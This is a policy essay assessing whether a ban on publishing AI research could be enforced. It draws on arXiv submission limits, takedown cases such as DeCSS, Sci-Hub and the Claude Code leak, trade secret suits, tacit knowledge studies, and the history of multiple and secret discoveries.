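An author could reword a paper until it passed. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance, ten attempts would give her a 40 percent chance of success. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, and Avasthi notes that rejected papers count toward the total, so ten attempts would take one person five months. But the limit applies to the submitter and not to all the authors, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, so co-authors could take turns.

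The limit is a small test of how well a host can control its users. arXiv introduced it as a stopgap because low-quality papers were overwhelming its moderators. Submissions rose 4 percent from September to a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the new rule, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is little evidence, and submissions might have risen faster without the limit.

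Authors could also avoid a censor who screened only computer science by filing a paper on an optimizer under statistics or applied mathematics. Screening all of arXiv would mean checking about 40,000 papers a month. With the same 500 restricted papers among them, the same classifier would flag 2,450, four-fifths of them wrongly. Code would be much harder to screen because there is far more of it. By GitHub's count, developers created about 121 million repositories in 2025, or about ten million a month. A 5 percent error rate would produce about half a million false alarms a month, more than any plausible staff could review. Screening before release is therefore feasible for papers, but for code a government would have to accept far less thorough checks or rely on removal.

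The harm from missed papers depends on which ones the classifier misses, because papers contribute very unequally to progress. In the middle row, it misses 300 of 6,000 restricted papers a year. If all 6,000 contributed equally to a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the 300 would together give outsiders a gain of about 12 percent, which would be an excellent result if the aim were delay. But missing one paper as important as the one that introduced the transformer would give them about two years of ordinary progress. The classifier might also miss such papers more often, because it would learn from known methods and a breakthrough may not resemble them. If a government is trying to keep a particular method from a particular rival, missing a single paper that describes it would defeat the purpose entirely.

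### Removal afterwards

A censor who removes work after publication can wait for complaints or for signs that a method matters, but by then people will already have copies. arXiv treats an announced paper as part of the permanent record, and when an author withdraws one, earlier versions stay online. A government could order arXiv to change this policy, but arXiv also offers its whole collection for bulk download. *Monthly Submissions* (2026) counted 2,980,812 submissions by March 12, 2026. Software Heritage, an archive in Paris, systematically copies public code from GitHub and other sites, and the Internet Archive in San Francisco saves web pages. All three would probably obey a court order in their own countries, though private copies would remain.

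Most evidence about removal comes from copyright disputes. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a host generally avoids liability for material its users post if it removes the material promptly when the copyright owner complains. The law also forbids distributing tools that break copy protection.

The DeCSS case tested that second rule. DeCSS, a short program that decrypts DVDs, was released in October 1999 with the help of a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen. Film studios sued, and in January 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take the program off its website. In August the court also barred the magazine from knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. An appeals court upheld the order in November 2001, but the case did not erase the method. By then people had turned the program into a poem, a shirt and a prime number. David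 Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected many of these versions in an online gallery. Two programmers at MIT wrote a version 472 bytes long.

The same law worked much better against businesses. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, closed in 2004 after losing in court. RealNetworks launched a similar product in 2008, and a court soon stopped its sale. Anyone determined to copy a DVD could find a free program, but American shops did not sell a convenient, supported one.

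On October 23, 2020, after a complaint from the US recording industry, GitHub took down the main repository of youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, and 17 forks. Users quickly posted new copies, some on GitHub itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the program did not break copy protection in the way the complaint alleged. GitHub restored it on November 16 and promised $1 million for the legal defense of developers in similar disputes. The case is a weak test of whether removal works, because GitHub reversed its decision and no court had ordered the takedown.

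Sci-Hub, a site that offers free copies of paywalled papers, has survived much stronger measures. Its founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, runs it from outside the United States. A New York court ordered it to stop in 2015 and in 2017 awarded the publisher Elsevier $15 million in damages. A Virginia court awarded the American Chemical Society another $4.8 million that year. Sci-Hub paid neither award, and when it lost several of its web addresses, it moved to others. Daniel Himmelstein and colleagues estimated in 2018 that its database contained 85 percent of the articles published in paywalled journals.

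Yet Sci-Hub mostly stopped adding papers after publishers sued in India in December 2020. Elbakyan, who hoped to win the case, agreed not to add any while it continued, though the site did add a large batch in 2021. In August 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered internet providers in India to block the site. For a ban on new methods, the halt in new papers matters more than the survival of the old library, but it depended on Elbakyan's interest in winning one case.

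In the most relevant recent case, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in an update on March 31, 2026. The code is 512,000 lines long (Jenkins, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, 2026). It connects a model to a programmer's files and tools, and does not include the model's weights or the way Anthropic trained it. Within hours, people had copied the code to thousands of GitHub repositories, according to the security company Trend Micro. A post linking to it had more than 29 million views by early the next day (HKU, *Claude's code*, 2026).

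GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories after Anthropic sent it takedown notices over the Claude Code leak, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on April 1. At least one of them contained no leaked code, only a developer's small edit to a file in Anthropic's public repository. Anthropic then reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

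A programmer used other AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. According to HKU, the rewrite quickly became the fastest-downloaded repository in GitHub's history.

The Claude Code case shows that a host can remove thousands of copies within about a day, but also that removal can come too late to matter. The rewrite's implications for a publication ban are less clear. Copyright protects a program's text but not its ideas, so a rewrite may be legal, and this one could spread openly on GitHub even after GitHub had removed the original. A publication ban would cover the ideas, so GitHub would have to remove the rewrite too. But it could not find rewrites by following the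 links between forks, and AI tools now make them very easy to produce.

### Penalties on the host

A government can also leave screening to the hosts and fine them, or prosecute their managers, when restricted research appears. The hosts' staff know the material and the users better than officials do. US courts might not allow such penalties for papers and code.

If hosts faced penalties, Microsoft could pay large fines and employ thousands of reviewers, but arXiv could not. arXiv ran a deficit of $297,000 in fiscal year 2025, according to Physics Today, and depends on foundations, grants and voluntary membership fees. Although it has since raised enough money for its first three years as an independent organization, one fine of a few million dollars would be a serious threat. It would have good reason to reject anything doubtful or close its machine learning categories. At least one social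 science preprint server has already adopted a moratorium on technical AI research.

A host under threat of punishment would therefore probably remove too much. This would help someone who only wants less research, since the ban would block more research than its text prohibits. It would also make the MIRI draft's exemption for medical and other applied work hard to maintain. Moderators don't lose their jobs for rejecting a harmless paper on tumor detection, so they would reject it if they had any doubt. A law could reduce the problem by protecting hosts that follow an approved screening procedure, but this would let through any banned papers the procedure misses.

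Small hosts outside the United States are also vulnerable. Uberspace, a German company, hosted the website of youtube-dl, which linked to the program on GitHub. Three record companies sued Uberspace, and the website went offline after a Hamburg court ruled against the company in 2023. The program stayed on GitHub, where Microsoft had decided to defend it, so the ruling penalized the weaker company but had little effect on access.

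Hosts can also penalize authors without going to court. 404 Media reported that in May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, after which they must get new papers through peer review before posting them. A researcher quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) liked the aim but doubted that arXiv's staff could apply the rule at the site's scale. The same doubt applies to penalties for posting restricted research. But even a modest chance of losing access for a year deters researchers whose careers depend on publishing.

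### What control of a few hosts could achieve

Supporters of a ban can concede that copies would survive and still argue that controlling the hosts would accomplish most of what they want. There are few hosts, and they obey the law. Besides storing files, they make publication convenient, attach an author's name to a result, and let strangers find it.

Preprint servers, conferences and code repositories would be hard to replace. Researchers cannot read 40,000 papers a month, so they use search, citations and conference acceptances to choose what to read. A paper that moves between temporary websites is harder to find in these ways. Its author could leave her name off to avoid giving prosecutors evidence, but then the paper would not help her get her next job. Readers of unofficial copies also risk downloading malware. Trend Micro reports that criminals have been spreading it through AI-themed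 downloads since at least February 2026.

Sci-Hub has stayed convenient and searchable for years despite court orders, but it is a weak counterexample because every paper in it had already appeared legally in a journal under the author's name. Sci-Hub only had to copy the papers, and their authors risked nothing. A publication ban would act earlier, when the author decides whether to publish at all. DeCSS also had an advantage over an untested training method, because anyone could run the program on a DVD and see within minutes that it worked.

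The argument is strongest if all the countries with large hosts take part. Preprints.org, run by a Swiss publisher, posted over 30,000 preprints in 2025, according to *Preprints.org Releases Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is fewer than arXiv now receives in a month, but it is a working service outside the United States. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, runs Zenodo, which accepts papers and code from any field. China has Gitee for code and ModelScope for models. If China stayed outside the agreement, researchers there could keep publishing openly with full credit, and people elsewhere could read their work through any connection that evaded blocking. American authors would still risk prosecution at home, so they would publish less, but the ban would do little to limit their access to foreign work.

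A new host would also be cheap to start. Paul Ginsparg ran the first version of arXiv in 1991 on a computer under his desk, when it received about ten papers a month. Before that, according to Physics Today, string theorists exchanged manuscripts through an email list that the physicist Joanne Cohn had started in 1989. A list like Cohn's can run without a company that a government could fine, but someone has to know whom to include, and it reaches only the people on it.

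## Conversation, job moves and tacit knowledge

Researchers also pass on methods without using a website, when they talk over lunch, give seminars, send private messages, supervise students or change jobs. Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers teaching and supervision, but a conversation leaves no file that a government can order someone to delete.

### How methods travel without publication

People can pass on a very short method in a remark at a party. At a seminar, the audience can spend an hour asking about details the speaker skipped. A doctoral student who works beside her supervisor for years picks up habits that neither of them could list. An engineer who changes employers brings what she remembers, and her new colleagues can question her for as long as she stays.

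Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get* (2026) that he often talks to researchers at the leading companies. Those he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employers would allow, but others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets. He also hears gossip about one company from friends at another. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human contact as the most serious threat to secret methods. They thought even the weakest attacker in the study, an amateur with a few days and $1,000, could learn something from former employees or by tricking current ones.

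People who wanted to hide an exchange could use encrypted messages, meet in person, or discuss restricted work while claiming to discuss permitted work. These methods depend on trust, so they are slower than publishing a paper on arXiv, which can reach thousands of readers in a day. If ten people know a method and half of those who know it each tell one new person every year, about 76 people will know it after five years. If everyone who knows it tells two new people every year, about 2,400 will. A ban could not stop every conversation, but fear of prison might bring the spread closer to the slower rate.

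### What company secrecy achieves

AI companies try to prevent the same conversations for commercial reasons. They limit what researchers publish and have staff sign confidentiality agreements. Many employees also own shares that could lose value if a rival catches up, an incentive to keep quiet that a government could not easily provide.

Buck Shlegeris guesses that inside access to a leading company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. He was thinking of information that helps with AI safety, and he considers algorithms the least important kind of inside knowledge. If the figure applied to methods and efficiency grew tenfold a year, outsiders' methods would be less efficient by a factor of about 1.6.

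Some secrets last longer. By his count, OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, although the press had reported rumors of the project, under the name Q*, by November 2023. People at Anthropic and OpenAI also knew how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data before DeepMind published the answer in 2022. These examples probably make secrecy look weaker than it is, because outsiders can only list the secrets that came out.

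Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for secret methods by comparing the benchmark scores and training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The developer's identity explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences in scores, whereas companies with the same compute should get similar results at any given time if every useful method leaked at once. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Progress shared by the whole field made training 7.5 times as efficient over the same period.

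The developer effects include private data, engineering skill and the use of larger models as teachers, so they probably overstate what secret methods contribute. They also matter less for the best models, where compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Secrecy seems to preserve real differences in efficiency between companies, but it has had little effect on which company leads.

Companies may become more secretive. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Interviewees also mentioned pressures against secrecy, including commercial incentives, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

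### What trade secret law protects

Companies increasingly use trade secret suits against rivals and former employees, partly because other intellectual property law protects AI technology poorly, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (2026). Recent cases suggest that trade secret law works much better against people who take files than against people who use what they remember.

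In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. Ding had copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account over about eleven months, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors had a record of the copying, which they would not have had if Ding had described the technology to someone instead.

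Elon Musk's company xAI had less success against its rival OpenAI. In August 2025 it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets to take to OpenAI, and a month later it sued OpenAI. A court order stopped Li from taking the job, and OpenAI withdrew its offer, according to Ars Technica's *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*. But in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI for the second time, without letting xAI amend it again, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. xAI had pointed out that eight of its employees left for OpenAI around the same time. Lin held that asking recruits about their past projects is routine in hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft.

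Apple's dispute with OpenAI is about hardware, not training methods, but it shows how many people can move between two companies. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, one of whom allegedly kept a company laptop and used a software flaw to download dozens of confidential files (The Irish Times, *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft*, 2026). OpenAI countersued in November and said that 400 people had left Apple to join it (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). Apple could not plausibly investigate what each of those people remembers.

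An employer would mostly have no right to stop departing staff from using what they know, because trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes. California, where many AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Britain is more willing to enforce such contracts, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain from working for rivals for up to a year. Staff would still remember a method after a year, but rivals may have caught up by then.

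A publication ban could go further than trade secret law by making it a crime to describe a restricted method to anyone. It would also remove much of the reward for leaking, since companies could not legally hire a researcher for her knowledge of restricted methods. But prosecutors would have to prove what she said in a private conversation, and there would often be no injured employer to notice and complain.

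Organizations can keep secrets better than most AI companies do now. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary researcher who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. At a company with no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third of five security levels, someone with clearance writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer. At the fifth level, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and she does not know who is on the other team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that the two highest levels would slow research and might require government help. Slower research would be a serious drawback for a company, but it would suit someone who wants less research done.

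### How long a secret survives

The number of people who know a secret strongly affects how long it lasts. Suppose each of n people independently has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. The probability that nobody does is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1 percent, a secret held by 150 people has an 86 percent chance of lasting the year, and one held by 5,000 people has less than a 1 percent chance.

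| People who know | Survives 1 year | Survives 5 years | Time until a leak is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 90% | 35 years |
| 150 | 86% | 47% | 4.6 years |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% | 8 months |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | Almost never | 7 weeks |

Nobody has measured p, and 0.1 percent may be much too low for casual talk among friends, so the table is more useful for comparing groups. For a group of 5,000 to have the same 86 percent chance of keeping a method secret as a group of 150, a company would have to reduce each person's risk of leaking it to about one in 33,000 a year. Telling fewer people would be far easier, but a company cannot always do that because many methods are useful only if a lot of engineers apply them.

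The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which is wrong in several ways. One is that a single event sometimes exposes everything. In 2023, a breach at OpenAI revealed details of its internal AI development. An intruder who can read a shared archive does not need any employee to talk, so breaches add a risk that hardly depends on how discreet the staff are.

The risk per person also changes from year to year, for example with layoffs or a dispute over the company's direction. Suppose that p is 0.01 percent in nine years out of ten and 0.91 percent in the tenth. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the probability that a secret held by 5,000 people survives a randomly chosen year rises from less than 1 percent to about 55 percent, because the leaks are concentrated in the bad years. A large group may therefore keep its secrets for longer than the average risk suggests and then lose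 many at once.

A leak may reach only a few people. An engineer who tells one friend about a method adds one person to those who know it, and that friend may not have signed a confidentiality agreement. If the aim is to keep the method from a particular rival, a leak can defeat that aim if the chain of friends reaches someone who works there. If the aim is delay, a few private leaks may do little harm.

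### Skill that papers leave out

Someone who learns of a method may still lack the know-how to make it work. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this know-how tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a manual.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied British groups trying to copy a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. The groups could read published descriptions of the laser, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had personal contact with people who already had one, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Talking to someone who knew the literature but had never built the laser did not help, and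 even contact with someone who had a working laser did not guarantee success.

Rival laboratories kept some of the missing information secret by answering questions truthfully but volunteering little. Other information went unshared because the people who had it did not know they had it. In a later case, Collins followed a physicist whose new laser failed partly because a wire was too long. Earlier builders had kept the wire short enough without realizing that its length mattered.

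Machine learning is better documented than laser building in one respect, because a researcher who shares working code passes on every step exactly, including steps whose importance she never noticed. But code doesn't show what to do when something goes wrong. When Meta trained its OPT-175B language model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, and the engineers repeatedly changed settings by hand when training became unstable. Meta published the engineers' logbook, so a reader can see what they did, but would still have to judge which remedy suits a different failure.

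### Whether a skill can disappear

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, the world would in an important sense lose the ability to build them. Textbooks would preserve the physics, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover the skills.

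Part of their evidence is historical. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000 (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the argument as a chapter). In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it (MacKenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, 1995). This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war.

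The interviews are stronger evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer programs of up to a million lines did not replace judgment, and that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook but gave up. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers, by one interviewee's count. Designers have an interest in saying their work needs long experience, but that interest less easily explains why the textbook was abandoned.

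An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore hired three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons design to see whether they could design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in less than three years. They never had to build it, though, and Los Alamos met many of its unexpected problems during building.

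MacKenzie and Spinardi concede three limits to their argument. Later builders know that a nuclear weapon can be built and roughly how hard it is. They can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power and other industries. There may also be simpler ways to make a crude weapon.

### Which way tacit knowledge cuts

The laser and bomb cases suggest two reasons a publication ban might work. A leaked paper would be less useful to someone who couldn't ask its author questions. And if nobody could legally practice forbidden research, skilled researchers would gradually lose their skills and retire without successors.

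The loss would probably be too slow to matter much in the first years of a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a gap of about two generations. Many thousands of people already have relevant skills, and their knowledge would remain useful for years. Skilled people also need less help from publications. By one estimate, if OpenAI had released the training code for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, Meta would have saved about two weeks in building an equivalent, and EleutherAI, a volunteer group, about two months on a smaller model.

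The limits that MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded are also more serious for machine learning. Everyone knows that powerful language models are possible. The MIRI draft permits medical and other applied research, so people doing that work would keep practicing most of the ordinary skills of training a model. Relearning is also easier, because a researcher can test a change on a small model within hours, whereas a bomb designer might wait a long time for one test.

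The skill of running very large training jobs is the most likely to fade, because few people have it and the MIRI draft's cap on compute would leave them nowhere legal to practice. Losing this skill would slow anyone who later tried to build a frontier model in secret or after leaving the agreement. It would do little to stop small groups from looking for methods that work on modest hardware, since they could keep practicing with a few chips.

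### AI systems as a source of skill

This assumes that the skill is in people's heads. AI systems learn from code, forum posts and manuals as well as papers, so they can supply many details that an author left out but someone else wrote down. They can also run a program, read the error and try again, which is how people acquire much of their tacit knowledge. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested how well AI systems could turn a description of a method into working code.

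Starace and colleagues' *PaperBench* (2025), from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of each of 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch, without the authors' code. A separate computer runs the agent's program, and then another AI grades the work against a checklist for that paper. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 small requirements in total. The papers' authors helped write them, and some clarified their methods or shared additional material, which suggests that the papers alone left gaps.

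The best agent in the original tests met 21 percent of the requirements, weighted by importance. On three of the papers, researchers who had doctorates or were working toward them scored 41 percent after 48 hours, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's o1. The simple agents in these tests gained little after the first hour, as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) points out, while the people kept improving.

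Agents soon did much better on a lighter version of the test, which grades the code without running it or checking the results. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Hong Kong reported that their agent, DeepCode, scored 76 percent on the three papers, slightly above the human researchers' 72 percent. This is an advance in turning papers into code, but it is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the hidden difficulties often appear only when someone runs the program.

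*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what a recipient could do with a leaked method. Its 19 tasks come from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In each task, an AI agent receives the program that held one record and must match the speed of the next. It may also get a hint about the improvement, as pseudocode (an outline of a program in nearly plain English), a text description or a short paper. The score is the share of the speed gain that the agent recovers. For example, if the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches nine, it scores 50 percent.

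The agents recovered less than a fifth of the gain on average without hints. Hints helped, but the agents still recovered less than half, even though they had the previous program and a description of what to change. For the models of early 2025, a leaked description was useful but far from enough to reproduce the full gain.

Those models are now several generations old, so both sets of original scores are best read as a starting point. Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Better models would make a short leak useful to many more people, including those who could not have implemented the method themselves. The models would have more trouble with knowledge that nobody outside a few companies has written down, such as how to rescue a very large training run.

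AI tools can also spread that private knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another without authorization. If a company trains a model on its internal code and discussions, anyone who steals the weights may also get some of the engineers' know-how.

The strongest reason to doubt that skills would fade under a ban is that anyone who has already downloaded a capable model can keep it for decades, along with whatever it has learned about training other models. They can also copy it for someone else in hours. Scher concludes that a secret research project now needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at research.

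## Independent rediscovery and the number of people who could do it

Even if nobody leaks a method, other people may find it. A researcher who has never heard of a secret optimizer can read the same textbooks as its inventor and may be trying to fix the same problem. A ban on publishing doesn't stop her from reaching the same answer, although it may leave her with less to build on. How long secrecy keeps a method from others therefore depends on how many people are working on the same problem and how likely each is to succeed.

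### Multiple discovery

When two or more people reach the same result independently, sociologists call it a multiple discovery. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each invented, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a culture has the earlier ideas it depends on and enough capable people.

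In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had examined in detail, each made independently by more than one person. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had between five and nine. Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries look unique only because other researchers stopped when they saw the result in print.

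Merton's counts allow a rough estimate of how often an idea has more than one discoverer. If luck alone decides who finds what, and an idea has μ discoverers on average, then the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, in which ideas with three discoverers are μ/3 times as common as ideas with two. Merton counted 51 ideas with three discoverers and 179 with two, which gives a μ of about 0.85. At that value, 43 percent of the available ideas have no discoverer, 36 percent have one, and 21 percent have two or more. So a little over a third of discovered ideas have more than one discoverer.

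The true share could be lower, because Merton studied well-known discoveries, for which historians had looked for rival discoverers, and some of the supposed matches were loose. Thomas Kuhn showed in 1959 that the dozen people credited with the conservation of energy had found noticeably different things. The share could also be higher, because most people stop searching for a result once it is published. Under an effective ban they would keep searching, and more of them would eventually find it.

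Machine learning researchers often discover the same method independently. In December 2013 two researchers in Amsterdam posted a method for training models that generate images, now called the variational autoencoder, and three researchers at DeepMind posted essentially the same method a month later. Teams at Google and DeepMind separately invented speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a small one draft its text. In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev and a team at Meta both found that rescaling the numbers that mark each token's position lets a model read much longer texts. If the first discoverers had not published, they would have delayed each method by a few months at most.

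### Three measured delays

Measuring how much time secrecy gained requires knowing when insiders found a method and when an outsider published it. Organizations rarely disclose when they found a method, but that date is known fairly well in three cases.

The earliest case is public-key cryptography. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to have to share a key safely beforehand. With a public-key system, the recipient publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a different one for unlocking them. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. GCHQ had no practical way to do it until November 1973, when Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined, found one in an evening after a colleague described the problem. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a related way for two people to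 agree on a key over an open line.

GCHQ kept all of this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and Williamson's key exchange in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found what was essentially Cocks's method in April 1977. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had also been working on the problem since 1974. GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, two decades after the methods became public.

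Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. It is a way to attack a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracking how the differences change. IBM's designers knew about it by 1974, while working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and built the cipher to resist it. They kept quiet at the request of the National Security Agency. Outsiders could study the cipher from 1975, but for years they could not work out what attack it was built to resist. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990.

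The third case is the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1. When OpenAI released a preview of the model in September 2024, it withheld the training algorithm and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On January 20, 2025, two Chinese companies published papers on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, models with similar results. Both papers reported that reinforcement learning with rewards mostly for correct final answers was enough, without the elaborate search procedures or step-by-step grading that many outsiders had guessed o1 relied on.

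| Secret method | Known inside | Published by others | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| Cocks's encryption method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Williamson's key exchange | 1974 | November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| Training for reasoning, from o1's release | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months |

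The four months understate how long OpenAI was ahead. By Shlegeris's count, it had kept o1 secret for ten months before releasing it, which makes 14 months in total. At release, OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more thinking time, so competitors knew roughly what to try and that it would work. The rediscovery may not have been fully independent, either. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs.

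Two differences between the cases explain much of the spread. Few people worked in academic cryptography in the 1970s, and its main annual conference, CRYPTO, started only in 1981, while thousands of well-funded people were looking for o1's method. IBM's cipher also gave little sign that a new kind of attack existed, while anyone could see that o1 was better at mathematics. A ban that stopped companies from selling improved models would remove that sign.

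These delays are also a biased sample, because the table omits secret methods that nobody has rediscovered. In every case, the later discoverers were free to publish. Diffie and Hellman ended GCHQ's secret by writing a paper, which they could not legally have done under a worldwide publication ban. Under such a ban, someone who rediscovered a restricted method might use it privately and leave everybody else still searching. The historical delays therefore probably underestimate how long a ban would keep a method from the public. They are more relevant to a determined rival that does its own research, since the rival only has to find the method.

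### How many people could find a method

Scher and colleagues give several population estimates in the notes to their draft treaty. Some have a clearer basis than others.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, and one executive's estimate of under 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 named contributors to six models, rounded up |
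| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | None given |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies, which total 896,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million Hugging Face users, 4.8 million students of a popular online course, 47 million professional software developers |

Scher and colleagues' estimate of 5,000 people is uncertain. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 contributors, while the paper on the Chinese model Kimi K2 lists 168. Google probably did not need seven times as many people to build a comparable system, so contributor lists partly reflect how generously a company gives credit. They include people who collected data or ran servers and may never have invented a training method. Anthropic and xAI do not publish usable lists, which is why Scher and colleagues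 rounded up by so much.

The larger figures overcount, because they include people who could contribute very little. Many students drop out of online courses, and a Hugging Face account requires no skill. The conference figure presumably counts some people more than once. NeurIPS recruited 20,000 or more reviewers in 2025, which is a firmer number in the same range, since the organizers at least considered these people able to judge a machine learning paper. Scher's overall estimate is that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development.

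The number of people who could rediscover a method depends on the method. The hobbyist who extended a model's reading length needed an open model, a little mathematics and some patience, and hundreds of thousands of people probably had those. Finding out how best to divide a very large compute budget takes many expensive training runs, which only a few dozen teams could have afforded. David Luan, the Amazon executive who put the number below 150, was counting people he would trust with an enormous amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Someone outside that group could still have the idea such a project needs.

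The people who could develop a new approach outside today's machine learning are the hardest to count. Scher and colleagues concede that such work might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Those capable of it may not be AI researchers, so a government that watched the 5,000 most obvious candidates could miss them.

It also matters whether one counts people or groups. Five thousand people in ten companies are closer to ten separate searchers than to 5,000, because colleagues share results and divide up the work. Each company is much more likely to succeed than a person alone.

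### A simple model of the wait

Suppose m groups work separately, and each has a constant chance of finding a particular method, at a rate of r per year. The probability that one group has still not found it after t years is e^(−rt). The probability that none of them has is

e^(−rt) × e^(−rt) × … (m times) = e^(−mrt),

and the expected wait until the first discovery is the area under that curve, 1/(mr).

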